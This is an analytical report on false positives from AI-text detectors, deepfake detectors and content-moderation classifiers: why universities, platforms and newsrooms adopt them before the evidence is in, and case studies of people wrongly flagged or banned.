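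The Maps figures are more recent and come from a clearer method. Google estimates that its automated decisions were right for 93 percent of contributions in English, but only 80 percent in Icelandic, 76 percent in Irish and 72 percent in Maltese. Sampling error can't explain the gap between English and Maltese, since the 95 percent confidence interval for Maltese runs from 64 to 79 percent and the one for English starts at 87. Accuracy was 94 percent in both Norwegian and Greek, so it isn't always lower in small languages.

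A shortage of reviewers who know the language could help explain the lower accuracy in Irish and Maltese, for which Google listed no Maps moderators. But Google also listed none for Bulgarian, where accuracy was 88 percent. The shortage may also make the accuracy estimates less reliable, since someone had to decide which Maltese contributions broke the rules, and Google notes that reviewers sometimes use translation tools. Poor labels could make the software look better or worse than it is.

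EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili training data, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages. An average over all users can easily hide this problem. The Oversight Board therefore wants companies to stop judging models by tests in English, or by combined tests in which English dominates.

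### Child sexual abuse material

Platforms search for child sexual abuse material by matching and by classification, which differ greatly in their risk of error. Matching software turns each image or video into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse files. It can't find newly made material, which may be the only sign that a child is being abused now. Google uses both methods, along with specialist staff, and offers other organisations a classifier that ranks new images for human review.

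A match can be wrong if somebody put an innocent file on the list, or if two different pictures have similar fingerprints. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for a proposed law on scanning cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching tool, mistakes one picture for another at most once in 50 billion times. For new images, it cites a classifier from the non-profit Thorn that can find 80 percent of the abuse material in a test set, with 99.9 percent of its flags correct. The figures for both tools come from people who developed them.

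The 99.9 percent would not carry over to a messaging service, because precision depends on how common abuse is among the files scanned. If half the files in the test set showed abuse, the classifier's false-positive rate would be about 0.08 percent. At that rate, if one in 100,000 images sent on the service showed abuse, the classifier would flag about 100 innocent images for every abusive one, and only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct. Both prevalences are invented, and a service could raise the threshold or have a reviewer check every flag first. But a legislator who read "99.9 percent" as the share of correct flags in real messages could overestimate that share by a factor of about a hundred.

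A temporary EU law from 2021 allowed messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material and required them to report the results, including errors. In its first evaluation, in December 2023, the European Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies had reported in different ways, so nobody could combine their figures into an error rate for the EU.

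Police figures give only a partial picture of how often the software is wrong. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to police in other countries. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 such reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law. Some of the remaining 48 percent were surely false alarms by the software, but others may have concerned material that is illegal in the United States and legal in Germany. Critics of scanning often count the full 48 percent as false alarms.

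Ireland's figures are older but separate these outcomes better. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020, confirmed 852 as abuse material and recorded 471, or 11 percent, as false positives. Most of the referrals fell into neither group. Both the German and Irish totals combine matched files, classifier flags and user reports, so it is impossible to tell from them whether innocent people ended up in police files because of a faulty list, a classifier or another person's mistake.

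## Why do institutions adopt these tools before the evidence is in?

Messaging services had been scanning for child sexual abuse material for more than two years before the European Commission first tried to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Universities and newsrooms have also used classifiers first and measured their errors later, if at all. The seven common explanations for this don't fit all three kinds of tool equally well. Several apply to AI-text detectors but hardly at all to moderation classifiers on large platforms, which build their own software. For deepfake detectors, there is little evidence for any of the explanations, since nobody seems to have counted who uses them.

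### A shock, and a product ready for it

When a threat appears suddenly, doing nothing looks negligent, so an institution wants a visible response before it has had time to test one. Universities faced this pressure in early 2023. Turnitin launched its detector four months after ChatGPT came out, and told Inside Higher Ed (2023) that it was responding to a call from educators. In the same article, Steven Williams, who managed teaching software at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), said that the university was only beginning to discuss AI writing with its instructors and that Turnitin's schedule left too little time to prepare. A recent survey had found that most faculty had no policy on generative AI yet, so many teachers got a detector before they had set rules on AI use.

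The pandemic had already caused a similar rush. Undark's *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors*, an investigation by the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup, reports a nationwide spike in Turnitin contracts in 2020–21, when students were working at home. Many California colleges also had more cheating cases that year. Cases fell when classes returned to campus and rose again after ChatGPT's release. The fear of cheating therefore had some basis, although a college that checks more papers will also find more cheating.

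Platforms respond to shocks by loosening the limits on classifiers they already use, as YouTube did when its reviewers went home in 2020 and Meta did early in the Israel-Gaza conflict. An expert with moderation experience told FRA, the EU's fundamental-rights agency, that during protests and other high-risk events, platforms may first take down everything their tools rate as potentially problematic, and human review may follow as much as 24 hours later.

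A viral fake puts a newsroom or a police force under the same kind of pressure. But when the Baltimore police assessed the fake recording of a school principal in 2024, they called in human experts. Urgency probably leads many journalists to try a detector, but little evidence links it to lasting adoption.

### Detectors that arrived switched on

The detector reached nearly all of Turnitin's customers on the same day because Turnitin added it to plagiarism software they already used. No university had to choose it, so urgency can't explain this rollout either. Turnitin told Inside Higher Ed that most customers could not switch the detector off, though it had made exceptions for a few. Vanderbilt University had less than 24 hours' notice. Williams worried that instructors would assume UCLA had vetted the detector because it appeared in the university's own system. UCLA's privacy, security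 and accessibility teams had not been able to review it.

In *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*, Colorado State University complained that neither institutions nor instructors could turn off the score, so every essay would get one. It also called the detector a "black box" and objected to working to Turnitin's timetable instead of its own. Customers who knew to ask could still avoid the launch. Colorado State did so by joining other members of Unizin, a consortium of American universities, in asking to go on Turnitin's "suppression list".

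By 30 June 2023, nearly 98 percent of Turnitin's institutions had the detector enabled in at least one account. The detector was on by default, so this figure mostly counts institutions that had left the setting alone, although Turnitin (2023) presented it as evidence of wide use.

Demand looked weaker when colleges had to pay for the detector separately. In March 2024 the California State University system signed a new contract for Turnitin's basic plagiarism checker, and campuses could add the AI detector for 46 to 48 cents more per student. The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025) reports that only six did. A system official told Turnitin that campuses wanted the detector but could not afford it. Turnitin offered a lower price for a system-wide purchase, the chancellor's office paid about $100,200, and 16 more campuses got the detector.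 Campuses may have wanted it, but they can't have wanted it very much, since a campus with 30,000 students would have paid about $14,400 a year at the original price.

CalMatters and The Markup traced more than $15 million in Turnitin purchases at 57 California institutions. That total spans several years and includes plagiarism software as well as AI detection. In 2025, Cal State paid Turnitin more than $1.1 million, of which $163,000 was the extra charge for the AI detector. A college that already has a Turnitin contract can therefore add the detector for a relatively small extra charge.

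Default settings also affect how teachers use the software. Once a college connects Turnitin to its online course system, the software scans every assignment unless someone changes the setting. A photography professor at College of the Canyons had largely stopped using the plagiarism checker but began reading its reports again when the college built it into the system where she read student papers. Scanning every assignment also lowers the share of AI flags that are correct.

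The end of the free trial is further evidence of the power of defaults. Wonkhe's *It looks like you're trying to assess a student* reported before the launch that Turnitin planned to charge for the detector from 1 January 2024. Southern Methodist University in Texas let its temporary licence expire on 31 December, citing the tool's "extremely limited success and negative track-record" (SMU, 2023). Baylor's use lapsed at the same time, and the Australian National University switched the detector off the next day. The price probably mattered, because universities then had to decide whether they wanted the detector at all, though the turn of the year is also a convenient time to change software.

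Large platforms build their own moderation classifiers, so bundling can't explain why they use them. It may partly explain the use of deepfake detectors, for example when a bank buys identity checks as a package, but journalists mostly seem to choose their tools one by one.

### Do legal deadlines force platforms to automate?

A law that gives a platform only hours to remove a post may leave too little time for careful review, and a fine for missing the deadline makes removal the safer choice. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in October 2017 and applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. Networks did not have to search for illegal posts themselves, but after a complaint they had 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and generally seven days to remove other illegal content. Fines for systematic failure went up to €50 million,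 according to ITIF's *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025).

Germany's federal government found in its evaluation of the law that networks removed or blocked only about 20 percent of reported items (Bundesregierung, 2020), although critics had predicted that they would delete almost anything users reported. The Counter Extremism Project had found similar rates at the three largest platforms, from 10.8 percent at Twitter to 21.2 percent at Facebook. The deadline was not hard to meet either, since networks made about 88 percent of their removals within 24 hours in the second half of 2019. Facebook reported using automatic systems to receive complaints immediately, which is different from using software to decide them.

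The German government said it could not judge the quality of the decisions behind these figures, so some of the removals may have been wrong. The figures also leave out posts that a network's own classifiers removed before anyone complained, so they would not show whether the law led networks to search more aggressively under their own rules. They miss many ordinary complaints as well. Facebook's special complaint form was hard to find, and the company counted only 4,274 NetzDG complaints in that half-year, compared with 843,527 at Twitter.

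The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, is much stricter. A platform must remove an item within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. But the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024) counts at least 349 such orders by the end of 2023, fewer than one a day across all platforms, and Germany issued 249 of them after Hamas's attack of 7 October. A large company can handle that many by keeping someone on call. A small one may find it harder to have someone available at all hours, but a classifier would not help much, since the authority has already identified the item.

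The regulation may encourage automation indirectly. After two orders within 12 months, an authority can declare a platform "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take further measures, which may include automated tools. No platform had received this label by the end of 2023, but FRA concludes from interviews with 62 experts that the prospect of receiving it can lead platforms to remove too much, and that the regulation has contributed to a growing reliance on automated tools. Some experts recalled that the largest platforms stepped up moderation when the EU first proposed the law, apparently hoping to prevent it from passing.

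FRA cautions that its interviews are not representative. It also reports that platforms recorded over 10 billion moderation measures in an EU database in the first half of 2025, and that more than half were fully automated. These data cover every kind of content, so they don't show how much automation the one-hour rule caused.

The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

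Platforms can find identical copies with matching software and do not need a classifier. The Act also covers both real images and AI forgeries, so a platform does not have to tell them apart and has little legal reason to buy a deepfake detector. But wrongly removing an image carries far less legal risk for the platform than failing to remove one it should have. Under the U.S. Code, a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

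Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $10 in staff time and lost goodwill. If the FTC penalised every violation, removing the image would cost less than leaving it up whenever the request had more than about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being justified. Even if the FTC penalised only one violation in 100, the cutoff would be about 1 in 54. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the TAKE IT DOWN Act to encourage a "somewhat aggressive approach", and The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) points out that the person who posted the image has no counter-notice procedure for contesting a false request. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, recommends automated detection to find such images before anyone reports them.

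Legal advice shows what the law rewards but is not evidence of what platforms have done. The German experience is also inconclusive, because NetzDG punished systemic failure rather than single mistakes. A network risked little by rejecting a doubtful complaint, whereas under the American law each refusal could bring its own penalty.

Universities have no comparable deadline for deciding whether AI wrote an essay, so this explanation does not apply to them.

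### Unverifiable claims and imitation

Buyers who cannot test a tool have to rely on the seller's figures. The day after Turnitin launched its AI detector, McMahon and Hutt (2023) told University of Manchester staff in *Use of AI (Artificial Intelligence) detection tools in Turnitin* that the company had not satisfactorily explained how the detector worked or how it had calculated its accuracy. Manchester had had no chance to test it and opted out. The University of British Columbia also declined, explaining that the tool had been released too quickly for its normal vetting (UBC, 2023). The University of Greenwich's *Our decision to opt-out of using Turnitin's AI detection tool* states that the university would never adopt technology without testing it first, particularly if it could affect student outcomes.

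All three universities treated the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. An unverifiable claim therefore can't explain adoption by itself, though it can make adoption easier where a default setting or public pressure already favours the tool. Vendors' numbers can also outlast trust in the vendor. When Vanderbilt and Washington State estimated how many students Turnitin's detector might wrongly flag, both used a rate that they attributed to Turnitin. (The FTC has since taken action over another detector company's accuracy claims.)

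Deepfake detectors are even harder for buyers to judge, because a tool can do well on one set of images and badly on the next. A large platform can test its classifier on its own posts, but its managers may not understand the results, and one of FRA's interviewees thought there was "a lot more faith in automation than is warranted".

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to copy others they see as legitimate or successful. A university administrator who can't tell whether a detector works can easily find out whether other universities use it, and may expect less blame for a mistake that everyone made. Vendors appear to expect this copying. A former Cal State technology official told The Markup that a university's size and reputation influence the price, because companies want a name like Berkeley's on their websites. In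 2021–22 UC Berkeley paid $2.11 per student for its Turnitin licence, while UC Irvine's continuing-education division paid $6.50 for the same product.

Yet most universities known to have followed their peers did so in refusing the detector. Manchester opted out "along with the majority of UK universities", and Bournemouth University's *Turnitin’s new AI writing detection capability* mentions that many others had made the same decision. Greenwich acted with other institutions and had the support of UCISA and Jisc, a similar body. Techzine reported that UCISA had worked with Turnitin to secure a temporary opt-out. Washington State also cited its peers when it cancelled the detector in 2026.

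Acting together gave the British universities that refused the detector bargaining power with Turnitin, so their refusals may not be imitation in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. Universities that adopted it rarely needed to cite another's example, because the detector was on by default and they didn't have to make a decision. Imitation among platforms is also hard to establish. Some share digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, which can spread one company's labelling mistake to others, but this doesn't show that they copied each other's decisions to automate.

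### Hidden errors and other people's costs

A university that punishes an innocent student usually doesn't find out. Suppose a detector flags 100 papers and is right about 63 of them, as in the earlier example with 2 percent AI writing and a 1 percent false-positive rate. If 12 of the 37 wrongly flagged students can prove their innocence, the university will count the other 25 as correctly flagged, and the detector will appear to be right 88 percent of the time.

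A university can discover a detector's errors by testing it on texts of known origin or examining its results closely. Pittsburgh, Vanderbilt and Waterloo tried detectors and then rejected them. Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023) announced the same decision after several months of use and testing. Universities that tested a detector and were satisfied had less reason to announce it, so these cases exaggerate how often testing ends in withdrawal. Still, they suggest that detectors stay in use partly because their errors go unnoticed. Unnoticed errors can't explain why a university adopted a detector in the first place, because the detector had not yet made any.

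Newsrooms are better able to discover a tool's errors, because the original of a disputed picture often turns up eventually. A bank may never learn that it turned away a genuine customer. Large platforms can recheck samples of their own decisions, so their errors are hidden mainly from users and regulators. An official who enforces the EU's terrorism rules told FRA that authorities could not know how much legitimate content platforms remove under their own criteria.

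Even an institution that knows its tool's error rate may have little reason to care, because most of the harm from false positives falls on others. Let B be the institution's benefit from the tool, H the total harm from false positives, and s the share of that harm that falls on the institution. The institution gains from using the tool whenever B is greater than s × H, but the tool is worthwhile overall only if B is greater than H. When B is between s × H and H, the institution gains even though the tool does more harm than good.

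In the earlier case, AI wrote 200 of 10,000 essays and the detector caught 170 of them. The sums that follow are invented and leave out the licence fee. Each correct flag is worth $200 to the university, for a total benefit of $34,000. Each false flag costs $1,000, of which the university pays $100 in staff time and the student bears $900 in lost time, distress and the risk of a penalty.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Total cost | University's share of the cost | Does the university gain? | Is it worthwhile overall? |
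|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | $1,000 | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 98 | $98,000 | $9,800 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 490 | $490,000 | $49,000 | No | No |

Counting its effects on everyone, the tool stops being worthwhile at a false-positive rate of about 0.35 percent. The university keeps benefiting until the rate reaches about 3.5 percent, so between those rates it gains from using a tool that does more harm than good overall. A more accurate detector reduces this problem, as does making the university pay more for its mistakes, for example through compensation after a successful appeal.

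Correct flags also benefit honest students, who compete for grades with those who cheat, and employers, who rely on degrees. If each correct flag were worth another $400 to them, the total benefit would be $102,000, and even the detector with a 1 percent rate would narrowly be worth using. In that case, an institution that considered only its own benefit might sometimes use too little detection.

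YouTube's decision in 2020 is the clearest example of this trade-off, because the company knowingly accepted more wrongful removals and creators lost their videos. Similarly, a student at Australian Catholic University had to assemble dozens of pages of evidence, a burden the university did not bear. But we can't tell from such cases whether the university adopted the detector because students would bear the consequences of its errors. A newsroom that calls a genuine photograph fake risks its own reputation, so it has more reason to be careful.

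### The case for adopting early

Early adoption can be reasonable, because waiting for validation also harms people. Before NetzDG, a German youth-protection organisation tested how platforms responded when ordinary users reported criminal content. YouTube removed 90 percent of it, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. When the organisation reported the same posts under its own name, the companies removed nearly all of them, so they were able to act on the posts but often ignored ordinary users. A two-year study of classifiers would not have helped the people those posts threatened or defamed. Even a delay of a few days matters to someone whose intimate images are spreading online.

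The largest platforms also have no obvious replacement for the software. Ten billion moderation measures in half a year come to about 55 million a day. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take roughly 38,000 people working eight hours every day, not counting the posts that someone would have to check and leave up. FRA is quite concerned about automation but accepts that platforms may need automated detection.

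Universities can similarly argue that an imperfect detector might reduce false accusations, because teachers without one still suspect students and make mistakes. In a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, described by Undark, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say that teachers had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, which the researchers attributed partly to teachers' bias. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers were much less reliable than commercial detectors. A detector's errors should therefore be compared with those of unaided teachers. A university can also turn the tool off later, as Vanderbilt and Oregon State did within months.

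This argument is convincing for severely abusive material, where a delay of hours does harm and a platform can restore a post that it wrongly removed. It is much weaker for Turnitin's AI detector, which launched in April 2023. Most British universities opted out, so waiting was possible, and a term of silent testing would have delayed any benefit by only a few months. Turning a detector off does not help a student who has already failed a course because of it. At most, the argument justified using scores as Turnitin recommended, to start a conversation with the student and never as the only basis for a misconduct finding.

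### How to tell the explanations apart

An institution that adopts a tool early for good reasons would take precautions that one adopting it without much thought would not. It would limit what staff may do with the scores, record the outcome of every flag, and set a date for deciding whether to continue. The minutes of technology committees would show whether universities did this. The purchasing records that CalMatters and The Markup obtained show what colleges paid, but seldom show why they bought the tools.

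Other comparisons could test specific reasons for adoption. If defaults matter most, uptake should fall sharply wherever a vendor asks customers to switch the detector on. If imitation matters, universities should follow their peers even when their own tests favour the opposite decision. Researchers could estimate how waiting in 2023 affected cheating by comparing British universities that opted out with similar ones that kept the detector, ideally through supervised exams instead of misconduct cases, which the detector would affect. To test the effect of deadlines, researchers could compare how the automated share of removals changed after 19 May 2026 for intimate images and for other content on the same platforms. A jump only for intimate images would suggest that the Take It Down Act caused it.

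On the present evidence, the drivers differ considerably between the families of tools. In the table, "strong" means good evidence links the driver to decisions to adopt, extend or keep a tool. "Weak" means the driver is plausible but the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "absent" means the conditions for it largely do not exist.

| Driver | AI-text detectors | Deepfake detectors | Moderation classifiers |
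|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency after a shock | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Bundling and default settings | Strong | Weak | Absent |
| Legal deadlines | Absent | Absent | Weak |
| Accuracy claims that buyers cannot check | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Imitation of peers | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Errors that stay hidden | Strong for keeping a tool, absent for first adoption | Weak | Weak |
| Error costs that fall on others | Weak | Weak | Strong |

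## Who was harmed by false positives?

Universities and platforms rarely announce their mistakes, so most of the known victims of false positives are people who complained and found a lawyer, a journalist or an adjudicator to take up their case. These cases show how badly a false accusation can harm one person, but not how often false accusations happen. Several of the best-known cases also involved a software bug, a hijacked account or a bogus analysis, not just a classifier's error.

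### One essay at Adelphi University

Orion Newby, an autistic student in his first term at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using AI, citing a score of 100 percent from Turnitin's detector. Newby denied it and sent the university results from two other detectors, both of which put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent. In December the academic integrity officer recorded a violation and told him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

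That was a mild penalty, but his parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. They hired a lawyer and say they spent a six-figure sum on the case. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026, more than 14 months after Newby received the zero. She cancelled the penalty and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. Her orders do not mention the tuition refund he had requested.

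Her main reason was an email that the professor sent Newby the day after the finding. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and he advised Newby to remind the office that AI had not written the essay. The judge concluded that this email undermined the accusation the whole case rested on. She also found that Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, had ignored his two detector results, and had let the officer who made the finding decide the appeal.

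Marber did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, although CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. In court papers quoted by Newsday, Adelphi called the detector reliable and said the professor had also considered the essay's content. The two contrary results don't prove that Newby wrote the essay, because detectors can miss AI text. The case is strong evidence that an unfair procedure harmed a student, but weaker evidence of a false positive.

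### Wrongly banned accounts

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026. Some users had posted pictures of chessboards or of item grids from the game Minecraft. According to the company's explanation, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material and sometimes flags innocent pictures as similar. The software should have paused the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the picture. A bug made it ban the account instead, and the ban stayed in place even after staff had cleared the user.

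The matching errors alone would have made these users wait for a reviewer, but the bug turned that wait into a ban. A more accurate matching tool would have reduced the number of victims without fixing the bug. Discord acknowledged the problem on 7 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), so the first victims may have waited about two months. Discord apologised and said it had unbanned everyone affected, although Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions a note on X that disputes this.

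Discord's figure, roughly one in 24,000 monthly users, is one of the few actual counts of wrongful bans. It is not a false-positive rate for the matching software, because Discord did not say how many innocent pictures the software examined or flagged.

Meta's bans are much harder to explain. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram users around the world complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often under its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. One of them, a former teacher from London, lost his Instagram account in May, and the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that a human moderator apparently confirmed the ban in June. Instagram apologised and restored the account at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. He feared that the police would come to his door, which was reasonable because Meta's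 *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) says the company reports apparent child exploitation to the American clearinghouse that works with police.

Journalists often got faster results than appeals did. Li, a reporter for the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, reports that RNZ sent Meta 18 suspended accounts and Meta restored 15, including some that it had suspended in March and kept suspended on appeal. This 83 percent rate can't be generalized to all of Meta's suspensions, because the 18 accounts came from people who had sought out a broadcaster. Meta may also have restored a few accounts without establishing that their owners were innocent, since a law lecturer told RNZ that large companies respond quickly to the media because they fear bad publicity.

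Li also cites Meta's figures, which suggest that mistakes did increase. Within a year, the share of child-exploitation actions that users appealed rose from 4.38 to 9.91 percent, and the share of content restored rose from 1.41 to 13.66 percent. If the second pair of figures refers to appealed content, successful appeals rose more than twentyfold, from about 0.06 to 1.4 percent of all such actions. This estimate is approximate because Meta decides some appeals in a later quarter. At the higher rate, about half a million of the 36 million pieces of content Meta removed for child exploitation in 2025 would have been restored, but that rate comes from one bad quarter and is a poor estimate for the whole year.

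The cause is unclear. Meta admitted only to an error affecting Facebook Groups. BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame* cites a South Korean lawmaker, who said Meta's Korean office had told her about a global crackdown on child sexual content. A crackdown could cause more wrongful bans through a lower threshold, a new classifier or hurried reviewers, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

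Some of the later cases began with hacking. In 2026 Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. The Brazilian journalist Emília Bizzotto told LatAm Journalism Review that Instagram had suspended her account twice since December, after someone hacked it and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content.

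In such cases a classifier may have judged the pictures correctly, but Meta blamed the wrong person for them. A more accurate classifier would not protect these users, because Meta would still have to check who controlled the account when the pictures appeared.

Meta told The New York Times that its new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. It added that older tools had banned the five users the newspaper asked about. The 13 percent figure may well be accurate, but Meta gave no error rate for the staff, so readers can't work out how many mistakes remain.

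Tumblr's case in March 2026 looks more like an ordinary classifier error. Its parent company told The Verge (2026) that an automated system had wrongly flagged "several users", including members of the trans community. The company turned the system off and restored the accounts. Without a total, or the number of other users flagged, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system flagged trans users more often than others.

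| Case | Apparent cause | Number wrongly banned | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord, 2026 | False matches, which a software bug turned into bans | About 8,400 | Bans lifted, with an apology | Up to about two months |
| Meta, child-exploitation rules, 2025 | Not established | Unknown | Some accounts restored, often after press enquiries | From two weeks to several months in reported cases |
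| JuneteenthNY on Meta, 2026 | Hackers seized the accounts | One account holder | Help from Meta after a newspaper intervened | Not reported |
| Tumblr, March 2026 | Errors by an automated system | "Several", with no total | System switched off and users restored | Not reported |

### Genuine pictures that people called fake

In March 2026, Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café because people thought they saw six fingers on his hand in an earlier clip and suspected he was dead. A score of 96.9 percent from the detector Hive seemed to confirm their suspicion. But other detectors reached the opposite conclusion, Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?* for the news agency AFP.

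The evidence that the video is genuine is far stronger than any detector's score. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact (2026) matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to a video of the same room from September 2025. Three forensic teams consulted by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, found no significant sign of AI and attributed the blurred background to a phone's portrait mode. Blachez and colleagues had suggested a filter or light edit, which would look much like portrait mode.

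The rumour of Netanyahu's death was already circulating when Hive produced its false positive, which gave believers a precise number to quote. Netanyahu answered with a third video, in which he appeared beside the American ambassador, a kind of witness that most people whose pictures come under suspicion don't have. Some viewers then began comparing his ears with older pictures.

American strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. According to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), opposition accounts abroad called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was real. The paper's account mentions no detector, so the case is evidence of the harm caused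 by a false accusation, but not of a classifier's false positive.

The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari faced an accusation that looked like a forensic finding but was not based on a forensic test. He had photographed victims of a strike in eastern Tehran on 1 March, and outlets including The Telegraph and The Guardian published his work. An X user then posted "heatmaps", coloured overlays that supposedly showed traces of AI, and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that AI had very likely generated all the pictures.

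anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, showed the heatmaps to two specialists. One found that they did not pick out any meaningful traces, and the other believed that AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. A second photographer had also recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari published his originals beside the edited versions and wrote that no proof would convince his accusers. He later deleted the post.

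In another case from the same article, an X account examined a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran using a real forensic method, which looks for irregularities in a file's compression. But the account applied it to a screenshot of an Instagram post, which has compression marks of its own. Its thread had more than 600,000 views. A perfectly accurate deepfake detector would not have prevented these accusations, though people might find them less convincing if they knew how often such tests fail.

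Human experts corrected the detector's false flag on the annotated video from the Georgian court case, and Wojciak and anlen do not report that anyone suffered harm. The video was genuine evidence against protesters, so accepting the flag might have helped the defendants by discrediting it. In a different trial, the same mistake could remove the only proof of an assault.

### Who is most exposed?

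In the Common Sense Media survey, Black teenagers reported wrongful AI flags twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. The survey is useful because it includes people who never made a formal complaint. But nobody checked who had written the work, and a teacher can suspect a student without using any software. The result is therefore evidence of unequal suspicion, not a measurement of detector bias, which requires texts of known origin.

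Students whose teachers check their work more often can also face more false flags, even if the detector has the same false-positive rate for everyone. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human essays, whoever wrote them, and that its errors are independent. An honest student whose teachers check ten essays has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag. If teachers trust another honest student less and check 20 essays, that student's chance is about 18 percent, almost twice as high.

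Newby is autistic, and so was the student whose case the Office of the Independent Adjudicator published in 2025. Two cases can't show that detectors flag autistic writers more often. Students in a support programme may be more likely to have someone to help them contest a decision.

Money and connections affect who gets a remedy and whose case becomes public. Newby's parents could pay for a lawsuit. One New Zealand woman paid Meta $30 a month to reach a human agent and still did not recover her account until RNZ asked about it. People who could not get a reporter's attention are mostly missing from the record, so it probably undercounts victims and overrepresents those with connections. The record may also include some people who broke the rules and denied it, since journalists can seldom see the content that led to a ban.

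More than 60,000 people had signed a petition about Meta's bans by July 2026, but anyone can sign, including people who never lost an account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) drew more than 750 public comments, many from users who denied posting anything related to child exploitation. The board had invited comments on a case about banned accounts, so it heard from people with a grievance. The comments are good evidence that users often don't understand why Meta banned them, but only weak evidence of how many bans were wrong.

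Suppose a survey finds that one in five students know someone who was wrongly accused of using AI. That is not a false-positive rate of 20 percent. If every student would hear about an accusation against any of 50 acquaintances, and accusations are spread at random, the survey result would mean that only about 0.45 percent of students had been wrongly accused:

1 − (1 − 0.0045)^50 ≈ 0.20

If students would hear about only ten close friends, the same answer implies about 2.2 percent. Neither figure is an error rate per essay, because each student submits many essays. The students who answer may also be wrong about a friend's innocence.

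### Harm to people nobody accused

Honest students may also guard against a future accusation by saving every draft and logging their work, leaving typos in an essay so that it looks human, or avoiding grammar software that the rules allow. Published cases give them some reason to do this. Newby's professor asked him about Grammarly and mentioned his use of it in the misconduct report. In the adjudicator's case, the student's planning notes became important evidence.

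Keeping drafts takes little effort and may even improve an essay. Students who add typos to avoid suspicion lose marks, and those who avoid a permitted grammar checker lose help that their classmates still use. This loss is probably greatest for students who rely on such software because they have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. Anecdotes don't establish how common these habits are, or whether students adopt them because of detectors or because teachers are suspicious in general.

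The total burden could still be large because so many people bear it. In the Washington State example with 10 percent AI-written papers, if students spent five minutes saving evidence for each human-written paper, it would take them about 11,100 hours in one term. If contesting a false flag took eight hours, contesting the 1,337 expected at a 1 percent false-positive rate would take about 10,700 hours. The five minutes and the eight hours are invented, and time is a poor measure of the distress of an accusation. But a university that counts only its false flags could overlook about half of the time honest students lose because of its detector.

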